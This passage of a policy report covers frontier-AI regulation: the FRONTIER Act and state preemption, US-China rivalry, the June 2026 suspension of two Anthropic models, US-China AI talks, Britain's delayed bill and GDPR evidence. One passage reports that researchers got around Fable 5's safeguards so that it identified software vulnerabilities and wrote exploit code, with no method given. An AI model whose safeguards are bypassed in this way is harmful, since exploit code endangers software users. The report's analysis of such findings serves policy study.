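The accord's promise of external auditing is more concrete than many of the Seoul commitments, but companies can abandon the accord just as easily. An auditor may also hesitate to criticise a company that chooses and pays it, and the accord gives no court or regulator the power to correct that. A federal or state law could make the audits compulsory and set rules for the auditors' independence.

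### A minimum that states may exceed

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's frontier safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It is stricter than any of the three state laws, judging by the duties in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to undergo yearly audits and follow a framework that met federal minimum requirements. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see their unredacted records at any time.

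The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The state laws largely avoid such restraints. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless a new finding justified renewal. Ordinary violations could bring fines of $1 million a day.

As introduced, the bill combined this higher minimum with a limit on state rules. Section 9 prohibited states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It preserved general laws, protections for children and rules on how people use AI. The prohibition was narrower than the June draft's, and some critics of that draft now supported the bill. They included Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group,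 according to a statement by Trahan carried by Capitol Releases. ARI thought the bill an improvement but still opposed the limit on state safeguards. It also objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Suppose Congress required companies to report incidents within five days. The revised version would replace California's fifteen-day deadline but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place. A federal ceiling would replace both, and New Yorkers would have to wait two days longer than under their own law.

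ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* offers a more detailed design for a federal minimum. A regulator would set safety standards for the few developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Later revisions could change the technical requirements but not reduce safety. Government examiners would check both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. A company that complied with federal law would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

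That design addresses much of the complaint about duplication while leaving states room to go further. A company would prepare one set of documents for the federal regulator and add only what a stricter state required. ARI's slightly earlier paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, was more willing to limit the states. It accepted that a strong federal law could displace state rules on the specific function that Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks.

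It can be hard to tell whether a state law is stricter than a federal minimum. One state might require reports sooner but define incidents more narrowly, and another might accept fewer auditors but give them more access. Companies would probably sue over whether such laws are more protective than the federal one. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by comparing state and federal duties one at a time and letting the stricter version of each apply. A draft by Republican senator Marsha Blackburn avoids ranking the laws by overriding state rules only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, likewise argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

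Industry objects, more practically, that a minimum gives companies new federal duties without the single standard they wanted in return. Trahan may lose her Republican co-author, Obernolte, for the same reason. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico, that Obernolte had not agreed to the revisions by the end of November and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Critics of stricter international rules fear a similar loss of partners. Here, though, the obstacle was a dispute over whether states could go further in future, since the existing state laws had not stopped Obernolte from co-writing a stricter federal bill.

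The November elections strengthened Trahan's position. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. But they will be four votes short of the sixty needed to end debate on most bills in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Trahan had not released the full text of her revised bill by 29 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January, she will have to reintroduce it.

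## Rivalry between the United States and China

Opponents of strict American rules often say that China would benefit from them. In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, said when announcing a hearing that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many such statements. OpenAI warned the White House that year of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

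The argument is that strict rules slow American developers, that China does not impose similar rules on its own developers, that the lost lead matters for American security, and that a weaker United States is less likely to reach a sound agreement with China. Only the last claim concerns the international baseline. The first three, even if true, show only that strict rules disadvantage the country that adopts them.

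### How much the rules cost American developers

The state laws on frontier models mainly require disclosure, and none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 probably delayed the company more than any American statute had. A law that let officials suspend a model's development, as the FRONTIER Act would, could delay developers far more.

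A rule's effect on the American lead over China also depends on whether it delays releases or slows development. Suppose the lead is seven months. A test that delays every release by a month cuts the lead customers see to six months, where it stays. A rule that slows development by a tenth shortens the lead by 1.2 months every year, so China would catch up in just under six years if it kept its pace.

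Even these figures may exaggerate the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused these developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT, that is, to train new models on their outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the agencies are right, a later American release also delays the companies that copy it.

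### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates AI more heavily than the argument assumes, but mostly to control content. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment, register its algorithm with the internet regulator and uphold "core socialist values". The official technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of its model's answers to a random sample of them are acceptable.

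Since September 2025, Chinese providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to step in when someone became dependent on it. Because of the rules, ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable customised human-like agents before the deadline, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

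| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance before a public launch | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway opinion | None required; developers may offer the government early access |
| Political content | Providers must uphold official values | No equivalent |
| Labels on AI output | Compulsory nationwide | Some state laws |
| Human-like companions | National rules since July 2026 | Some state laws |
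| Plans for preventing catastrophes | Voluntary commitments and guidance | Compulsory for large developers in California, with New York's law due in January 2027 |

China's binding rules address catastrophic risk much less than California's law does. The Interim Measures do not cover models that a company trains or uses internally without offering them to the Chinese public. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and a government-backed framework of September 2025 warns that people could lose control of AI or use it to make biological weapons. Both the commitments and the framework are voluntary, whereas California's law is binding.

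China does not match American rules on catastrophic risk, but this is not true of AI regulation in general. A Chinese chatbot company has to deal with a regulator before it launches, unlike an American one. If compliance work decided who led in AI, the Chinese company would be at a greater disadvantage.

Chinese officials seem to weigh their rules against the speed of AI development. The final Interim Measures dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand for truthful output. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri concedes that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. But if they do loosen rules for fear of falling behind, American deregulation gives them a reason to loosen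 them further.

### The gap, and why it reveals little about regulation

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Abiri instead cites a performance gap that shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Those figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which compared the best models' ratings on a website where users vote between two anonymous answers.

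The percentage is hard to interpret because the ratings have no natural zero. In February 2025 the best American model had a rating of about 1,385 and the best Chinese one about 1,362. A 23-point difference means users would prefer the American model's answer only about 53 times in 100. The votes did not measure whether either model could break into a power company's network.

More recent scores show a larger gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into an index, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. The leading American models had scored 53 earlier that month, so a single release added five points to the American lead. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*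 (2026). Converting the gap into months would require knowing when an American model first reached 46.

None of these figures isolates the effect of regulation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, although it licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that American sites have several times the computing power of Chinese ones. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford's 2025 index, though Chinese state funds narrow that difference. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not money.

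Even if a strict American rule noticeably slowed developers, the United States could stay ahead because of its chips. China could also catch up for reasons unrelated to the rule, for instance if Washington licensed more chip exports to China.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, the American government briefly held back two of the country's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to find and repair software flaws.

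On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), written by lawyers for Mondaq, called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

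The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order did not deny China any capability that the reported technique would have provided.

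The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. OpenAI also temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

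The episode suggests that developers do not necessarily move faster without strict laws. No statute set a standard for how serious a bypass had to be to justify a suspension, and Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specifics. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The models might have been taken offline under such a process too, but developers would have known in advance what they had to show.

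The order is a weak test of whether American restraint makes China speed up. It lasted less than three weeks, and it restricted who could use two models but not how Anthropic trained its next ones.

The closest thing to a documented Chinese response is an early July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry was considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models. Officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits could cover open-weight, closed and unreleased models. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI systems as a national security offence and tightening the rules on who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that Reuters's sources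 did not know whether or when China would act.

Business Standard's *Why China's AI model export rethink may force India to revisit AI* suggests that China may be following an American precedent. The timing only partly supports this, because the ministry had held its meetings over about a month, so they began around the time of the American order and perhaps before it. Two sources said officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the cybersecurity company 360, argued that China should build an equivalent. Both reactions were responses to the model's capabilities and would have made as much sense if Washington had never restricted the model.

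There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer cut safety work or accelerated training because of the order. If Beijing did copy Washington, it copied control over exports rather than a safety standard. Xiaomi was still publishing the weights of a leading model in September.

The order may have had more effect on third countries. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Thomas Vallianeth, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Business Standard that access to models had become a supply-chain risk and that companies would buy from more regions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors makes each one less careful. A restriction that leads more countries to build frontier models could therefore harm the baseline even if China did not react to the restriction.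 A domestic testing rule that did not limit foreign customers' access would give other countries much less reason to build their own models.

### What a lead is worth

Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, the United States and other countries would be in serious danger, KPBS reported. In June, CIA director John Ratcliffe had compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Even a lead of a few months could matter. If American companies can search their software with a model such as Mythos 5 before a hostile state has one, they can repair flaws that an attacker would otherwise find first.

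Abiri replies that leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up safety rules. He calls the opposing belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and makes three arguments against it. AI capabilities are software and spread within months, so deregulation gives no lasting advantage. Good rules do not slow innovation much and may help it by reducing uncertainty. Weak rules damage security directly, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then by making it easier to produce biological weapons, and eventually by encouraging companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

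Abiri's point about brief leads is weaker than he suggests. If a lead lasts only seven months, a rule that shortens it by two takes away a larger share of it than it would of a longer one, and defenders might have used those two months to repair their software. The claim that rules help innovation depends largely on evidence from environmental regulation, where a review Abiri cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that effects on competitiveness were generally small. That is a good reason to expect moderate costs from AI rules, but not to expect gains.

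He is more convincing on security. A lead makes a country safer only if the country uses it to protect itself, and a developer that skips testing to stay ahead may release a tool that its country's enemies need. Companies cannot use a model to repair flaws in advance if nobody has measured the model's dangers.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing is dangerous even for a country that might win. China could overtake the United States. The race could also start a war, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and each side might think it is stronger. A state might also strike first if it feared that its rival's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines, although Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this. Finally,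 the winner might build a superintelligence and lose control of it.

They conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should improve safety both alone and with others, to avoid provoking a race. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent. Their reading of China also calls for caution, because a country too short of chips to race may look as if it has chosen not to. Xi Jinping told China's leadership in April 2025 to master advanced chips and basic software, and in the same speech warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

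President Donald Trump rejects the case for slowing down. In September he called demands for government intervention part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to KPBS. People who share his fear can also argue that China's intentions may change faster than the United States could rebuild a lead.

Amodei's position has changed. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. In 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, while urging the government to keep restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. In his view, export controls preserve the American lead, and developers use some of that lead time for safety work. Someone who thinks the lead matters a great deal can therefore still support strict rules at home, provided that the export controls work.

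### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Trump went to Beijing in May, and Xi came to Washington in September. At talks the weekend before Xi's visit, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, focused on setting up a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

In a fact sheet published late on 25 September, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. A meeting for the dialogue is due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to the Express Tribune's *China,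 US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the two governments should have no illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where Pacific leaders gathered on 18 and 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

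| Subject | Where it is on record |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | The White House fact sheet and a Chinese statement |
| A channel for serious incidents | The White House fact sheet, without defining an incident |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview with CNBC |

These commitments require the two governments to talk and to warn each other, but they do not set a minimum safety standard. A developer in either country could ignore every testing practice without breaching them. The military point is the most substantial and the least secure. When President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing.

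Public accounts of the meetings don't mention American safety laws as an obstacle or as something to bargain with. California's law had been in force for almost nine months when the two presidents agreed on the dialogue, so it did not prevent the agreement. The American measures that angered Beijing were those aimed at China. When Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown combined with chip controls, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times described the essay as a Cold War playbook.

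The stated American objection to a stronger agreement was a dislike of rules. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The negotiators may have discussed domestic law in private.

American testing experience may still have been useful to the negotiators. A government whose experts have tested models, as the Commerce Department's did with Fable 5, has methods to offer in the kind of exchange Bessent described. This is an inference from his agenda, and he did not make the connection himself. The two governments also negotiated over trade, so either could have offered a trade concession in return for one on AI. They agreed to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for better tariff treatment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to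 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

The claim that a weaker United States would get a worse agreement, or none, remains largely untested. China would plausibly accept fewer limits if it were ahead, but a country that is far behind also has reason to refuse an agreement that would keep it there. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. Two cases prove little, and the later treaty had other causes, including satellites that let each side count the other's missiles. But they do show that a country can fail to get an agreement when it is far ahead and can still get one after losing its lead.

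A lead in AI can help a country secure an agreement if it is willing to share some of its advantage. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares discoveries in return for other countries' restraint. Amodei's proposal gives China less reason to accept, because China would be asked to slow down without getting the chips it wants.

### Britain's postponed bill

The argument from competition can also influence countries that host few frontier developers. Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Such a law would have made Britain's national rules stricter.

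In February 2025 the Guardian reported, in *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration*, that ministers had delayed the bill. Unnamed Labour sources told the newspaper that ministers wanted to align with Washington and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government said only that it remained committed to legislation and was refining its proposals. That June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

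As of September 2026, the government's published list of AI measures, the *Artificial intelligence update*, still included no frontier AI bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

If the sources were right, Britain at first waited for the United States, an ally, and not for China. The government's bitter dispute with musicians, writers and publishers over the use of their work to train AI is enough to explain the later delay. Ministers never said publicly that they were waiting for other governments, so the case supports only a limited conclusion. Worry about how Washington and the AI companies would react probably helped to stop a stricter rule before anyone could see its effects.

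Britain had waited, but by the end of November 2026 it still had no American standard to align with. Congress had passed no frontier-AI law, and the White House had chosen a voluntary accord. That month, Burnham proposed his Manchester Compact, asking developers everywhere for openness that British law did not yet require.

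## European privacy law: its costs at home and its spread abroad

The European Union exceeded an agreed minimum for protecting personal data long before it regulated AI. A 1981 Council of Europe treaty, usually called Convention 108, set that minimum. The EU adopted stricter rules in 1995 and replaced them with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. Economists have measured some of the GDPR's costs, and countries have had decades to join or leave the treaty, so there is firmer evidence here than for AI of how companies and partners respond to a stricter rule.

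Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data. It must report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours and let people see, correct and sometimes delete what it holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law also covers companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there.

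Privacy law is a poor test of whether restraint makes rivals reckless, because a company that misuses Brazilians' data does not endanger Europeans the way a badly controlled AI model might.

### A treaty that lets its members go further

Convention 108, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, requires each party to pass laws that keep personal data accurate, secure and limited to legitimate purposes. Article 11 preserves each party's right to grant people "a wider measure of protection". The savings clause of the Council's AI convention contains the same words.

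The privacy treaty also limits what a stricter party may do at its borders. A party could ask more of companies at home, but Article 12 of the 1981 text barred it, with narrow exceptions, from blocking the flow of personal data to another party just to protect privacy. A country that met the minimum could therefore expect to receive data from all the others.

EU law strained that bargain. Since the 1990s, European companies have been able to send personal data freely to a country outside the bloc only if the European Commission finds that country's data protection adequate. Otherwise they usually need special contract terms. Joining Convention 108 does not guarantee such a finding. Senegal, for example, joined in 2016 without one. But under the GDPR's introductory text, the Commission should take membership into account, which gives countries that want European data a reason to join.

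The treaty has kept growing and has 55 parties, eight of them from outside Europe. The Council of Europe's *Parties* lists opinions on nine requests to join from outside Europe, from Uruguay in 2011 to Argentina and Mexico in 2017. All but Burkina Faso have since joined. At least five of the nine opinions predate the GDPR's adoption in April 2016, so the GDPR can't explain most of this growth. But all nine countries applied after the EU went beyond the treaty in 1995, which is good evidence that a stricter rule need not drive partners away.

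The treaty's content has become stricter too. The Council of Europe adopted a modernised version on 18 May 2018, a week before the GDPR took effect. It requires organisations to report serious data breaches, to tell people who is using their data and why, and to examine the likely impact before they start using it. It also gives people a right to have their views considered before a machine makes a significant decision about them. A committee will evaluate whether each party's measures work, whereas the 1981 text largely left parties to judge their own.

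The treaty and the GDPR developed together, although this looks like a ratchet. The treaty's committee finished its proposals in November 2012, according to the Council of Europe's *Modernisation of Convention 108* (2012). That was ten months after the Commission proposed the GDPR and more than three years before the EU adopted it. The Council of the European Union's *Negotiations on the modernisation of the Council of Europe Convention* (2019), a declassified document from 2014, concerns the EU's preparations for the treaty talks while its own law was still a draft. Many of the same governments were negotiating both.

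The new treaty also accommodates the EU's rules on cross-border data transfers. A party that belongs to a regional organisation with harmonised data protection rules, as EU members do, can restrict transfers to another party. This removes a conflict between the treaty and the stricter EU law, but it weakens the treaty's promise to other countries, which can adopt the higher minimum and still have to meet the EU's requirements separately.

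The higher minimum, set by Convention 108+, is not yet in force. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's, on 15 May 2026, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) records that the treaty's committee was still urging members to ratify in June. The GDPR has protected Europeans for the eight years that the modernised treaty has been pending. If an AI agreement took as long to enter into force, national law would have to cover several generations of models in the meantime.

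### What the GDPR cost companies

The largest estimate of harm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they concluded that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

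The timing of the drop suggests that the GDPR caused it, but the evidence is mainly a before-and-after comparison, because apps reach customers worldwide and no clear group was unaffected by the law. Google was also changing its own rules. From August 2018, for example, it required new apps to support a recent version of Android, which may have discouraged some developers. Many apps have hardly any users, so the loss of a third of apps matters less than it sounds. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody knows in advance which ones will become popular. The estimate of users' losses also leaves out whatever they gained in privacy.

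Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018 in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper later published in a journal. After the GDPR took effect, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the American trend, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

Comparing Europe with America largely rules out a worldwide slump as the cause, because a slump would have affected both. But the gap could reflect a loss in Europe, a gain in America, or both. If each had €100 million of investment and €10 million moved from Europe to America, the gap would be €20 million, although Europe had lost only €10 million. The data also end about four months after the law took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

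At least one early effect of the law soon faded. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU, and the market had become 17 per cent more concentrated because sites tended to keep the biggest ones. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, though an effect on advertising suppliers remained. Some websites may have concluded that regulators would not punish them, so the rebound is not entirely good news for the law's supporters.

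Other costs were partly offset by gains. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied data from a company that serves online travel sites. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5 per cent once people had to give consent. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, and advertisers paid more to reach them, which made up for some of the loss. The study covers one company in one industry, so it does not show how common such offsets are.

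The studies are strong evidence that the GDPR imposed costs early on, and weaker evidence that the costs lasted. None of them shows where the missing apps or investment went, so they do not measure leakage, which economists have traced more directly in banking. The figures are also a poor guide to frontier AI, because the GDPR applies even to a two-person company with a mailing list, while frontier-AI laws apply to a few developers that can easily pay for lawyers.

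### How a strict rule spreads through the market

In Bradford's account, the Brussels effect depends on several conditions. The market must be too large for companies to abandon, and its government must be willing to set strict rules and able to detect and punish violations. The rule must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. A company cannot escape the GDPR by relocating to Singapore, because its European customers stay where they are. Finally, it must be cheaper for companies to follow the strict rule everywhere than to follow it only in Europe.

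The last condition depends on how the costs compare. Suppose a company earns €25 million a year in the EU before the cost of a new rule. Complying would cost €4 million for European customers and another €6 million for everyone else. If running a separate European version cost another €8 million, the company would save €2 million by applying the rule worldwide. If a separate version cost only €3 million, the company would apply the rule only in Europe. If complying in Europe alone cost €30 million, the company would leave the EU market.

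Companies responded to the GDPR in all three ways. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook offered new privacy controls everywhere. But Reuters reported that it was also moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which put them beyond the GDPR's reach. The Los Angeles Times blocked European readers.

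The broadest evidence that companies changed their conduct outside Europe comes from *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. The sites sharply reduced their contact with outside technology suppliers, including sites that the GDPR did not bind. Some of the sites it did not bind may have been following their suppliers or preparing for similar laws at home, and the study ends too soon to show whether the change lasted.

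Governments may copy European privacy law because they want the Commission to find their protection adequate, so that data can flow from Europe, or just because they prefer a tested text to drafting their own. Brazil passed a general data protection law modelled closely on the GDPR in August 2018. Japan agreed to extra safeguards before the Commission approved transfers in January 2019, but they covered only data from Europe, so Japan met the European standard for that data without giving all its own citizens the same protection.

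*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls the GDPR the clearest example of the Brussels effect and cites its influence on regulation in at least 120 countries. That figure overstates the GDPR's influence. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf had already counted 120 countries with data privacy laws in 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect. Many had followed the EU's 1995 rules or Convention 108, the international baseline, so European influence is plausible, but it had built up over decades and came partly from that baseline.

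Enforcement has been Europe's weak point. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads many of the most important cases. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold claim that the companies captured that regulator and so prevented enforcement. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, but only after the board of European regulators had instructed it to.

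### Four ways that rules can compete

In *AI regulation* (2025), an article in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, the same three researchers treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. The government can then step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and a company can still withdraw from the market. When many countries play this game at once, Lancieri and colleagues expect one of four outcomes.

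| Outcome | What governments do | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Regulate separately and tolerate some evasion | Adapt to each country and exploit some gaps |
| International harmonisation | Bridge their differences through treaties or mutual recognition | Support common rules that reduce their costs |
| Unilateral imposition | One large jurisdiction regulates early and strictly | Apply its rule worldwide |
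| Global fragmentation | Insist on their own regimes whatever the cost | Build separate products or leave some markets |

Privacy law fits more than one row. Convention 108 set a common minimum, the EU imposed part of its stricter standard on companies abroad, and Facebook kept some of its users under different terms. A stricter rule and a common baseline can therefore coexist for decades. The baseline is mainly at risk in the last row, where governments no longer accept each other's rules at all.

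Lancieri and colleagues consider both harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. They expect countries to guard their independence over computing power and training data, and to cooperate with allies where it benefits them. They wrote in 2025, before most of the leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice. The signatures make it look less likely that developers will withdraw from Europe, but they don't show that they apply the Code's standards to customers elsewhere.

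### What a developer can withhold from one market

Developers usually sell much the same frontier model everywhere, so a safeguard built into its weights will normally protect all their customers. They can vary the release date, features or filters by country much more easily than the model itself, and they can send incident reports only to the regulator that requires them. A rule that changes the model itself is therefore more likely to spread through market access than one that governs its launch.

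Testing falls between the two. Customers elsewhere can benefit from a European test, but unless the developer delays its launch everywhere, American customers may be using the model while the test is still running and would be exposed to the risk the test was meant to detect.

Companies can also split a service more easily by location than by person. Anthropic had to shut down two models for everyone in June 2026 because the American order required it to check users' nationality, which it could not do. A European rule on sales would not require that check, and companies routinely restrict services to certain countries.

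Open-weight models pose another problem, because a regulator can stop local businesses from using a downloaded model but cannot recall every copy. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of any system that governs only Western developers.

Sales rules are hardest to apply to what happens before training ends. A regulator's leverage comes from its power to refuse a sale, but a developer may train a model for months and then use it internally for months more before offering it to anyone. If a country requires a test halfway through training and a foreign developer skips it, the regulator may not find out until the developer wants to sell the model, after any danger during training has passed.

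Governments could require developers to prove what they had done earlier. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's head, Tshilidzi Marwala, proposes that companies be required to keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored each model, to gain market access. A developer that hoped to sell in a strict country would then have a reason to test on time. An inspector would still struggle to confirm afterwards that the records were complete, and a model kept for internal use would need no passport.

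The country where a developer works can supervise it directly. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes regulating the company as a whole once its spending on research or computing passes a certain level. The rules could then cover how the company guards secret algorithms, or whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. Few governments can do this. In October 2025 the other six G7 countries together had only about 7 per cent as much computing power as the United States, according to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025).

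### Certifying countries

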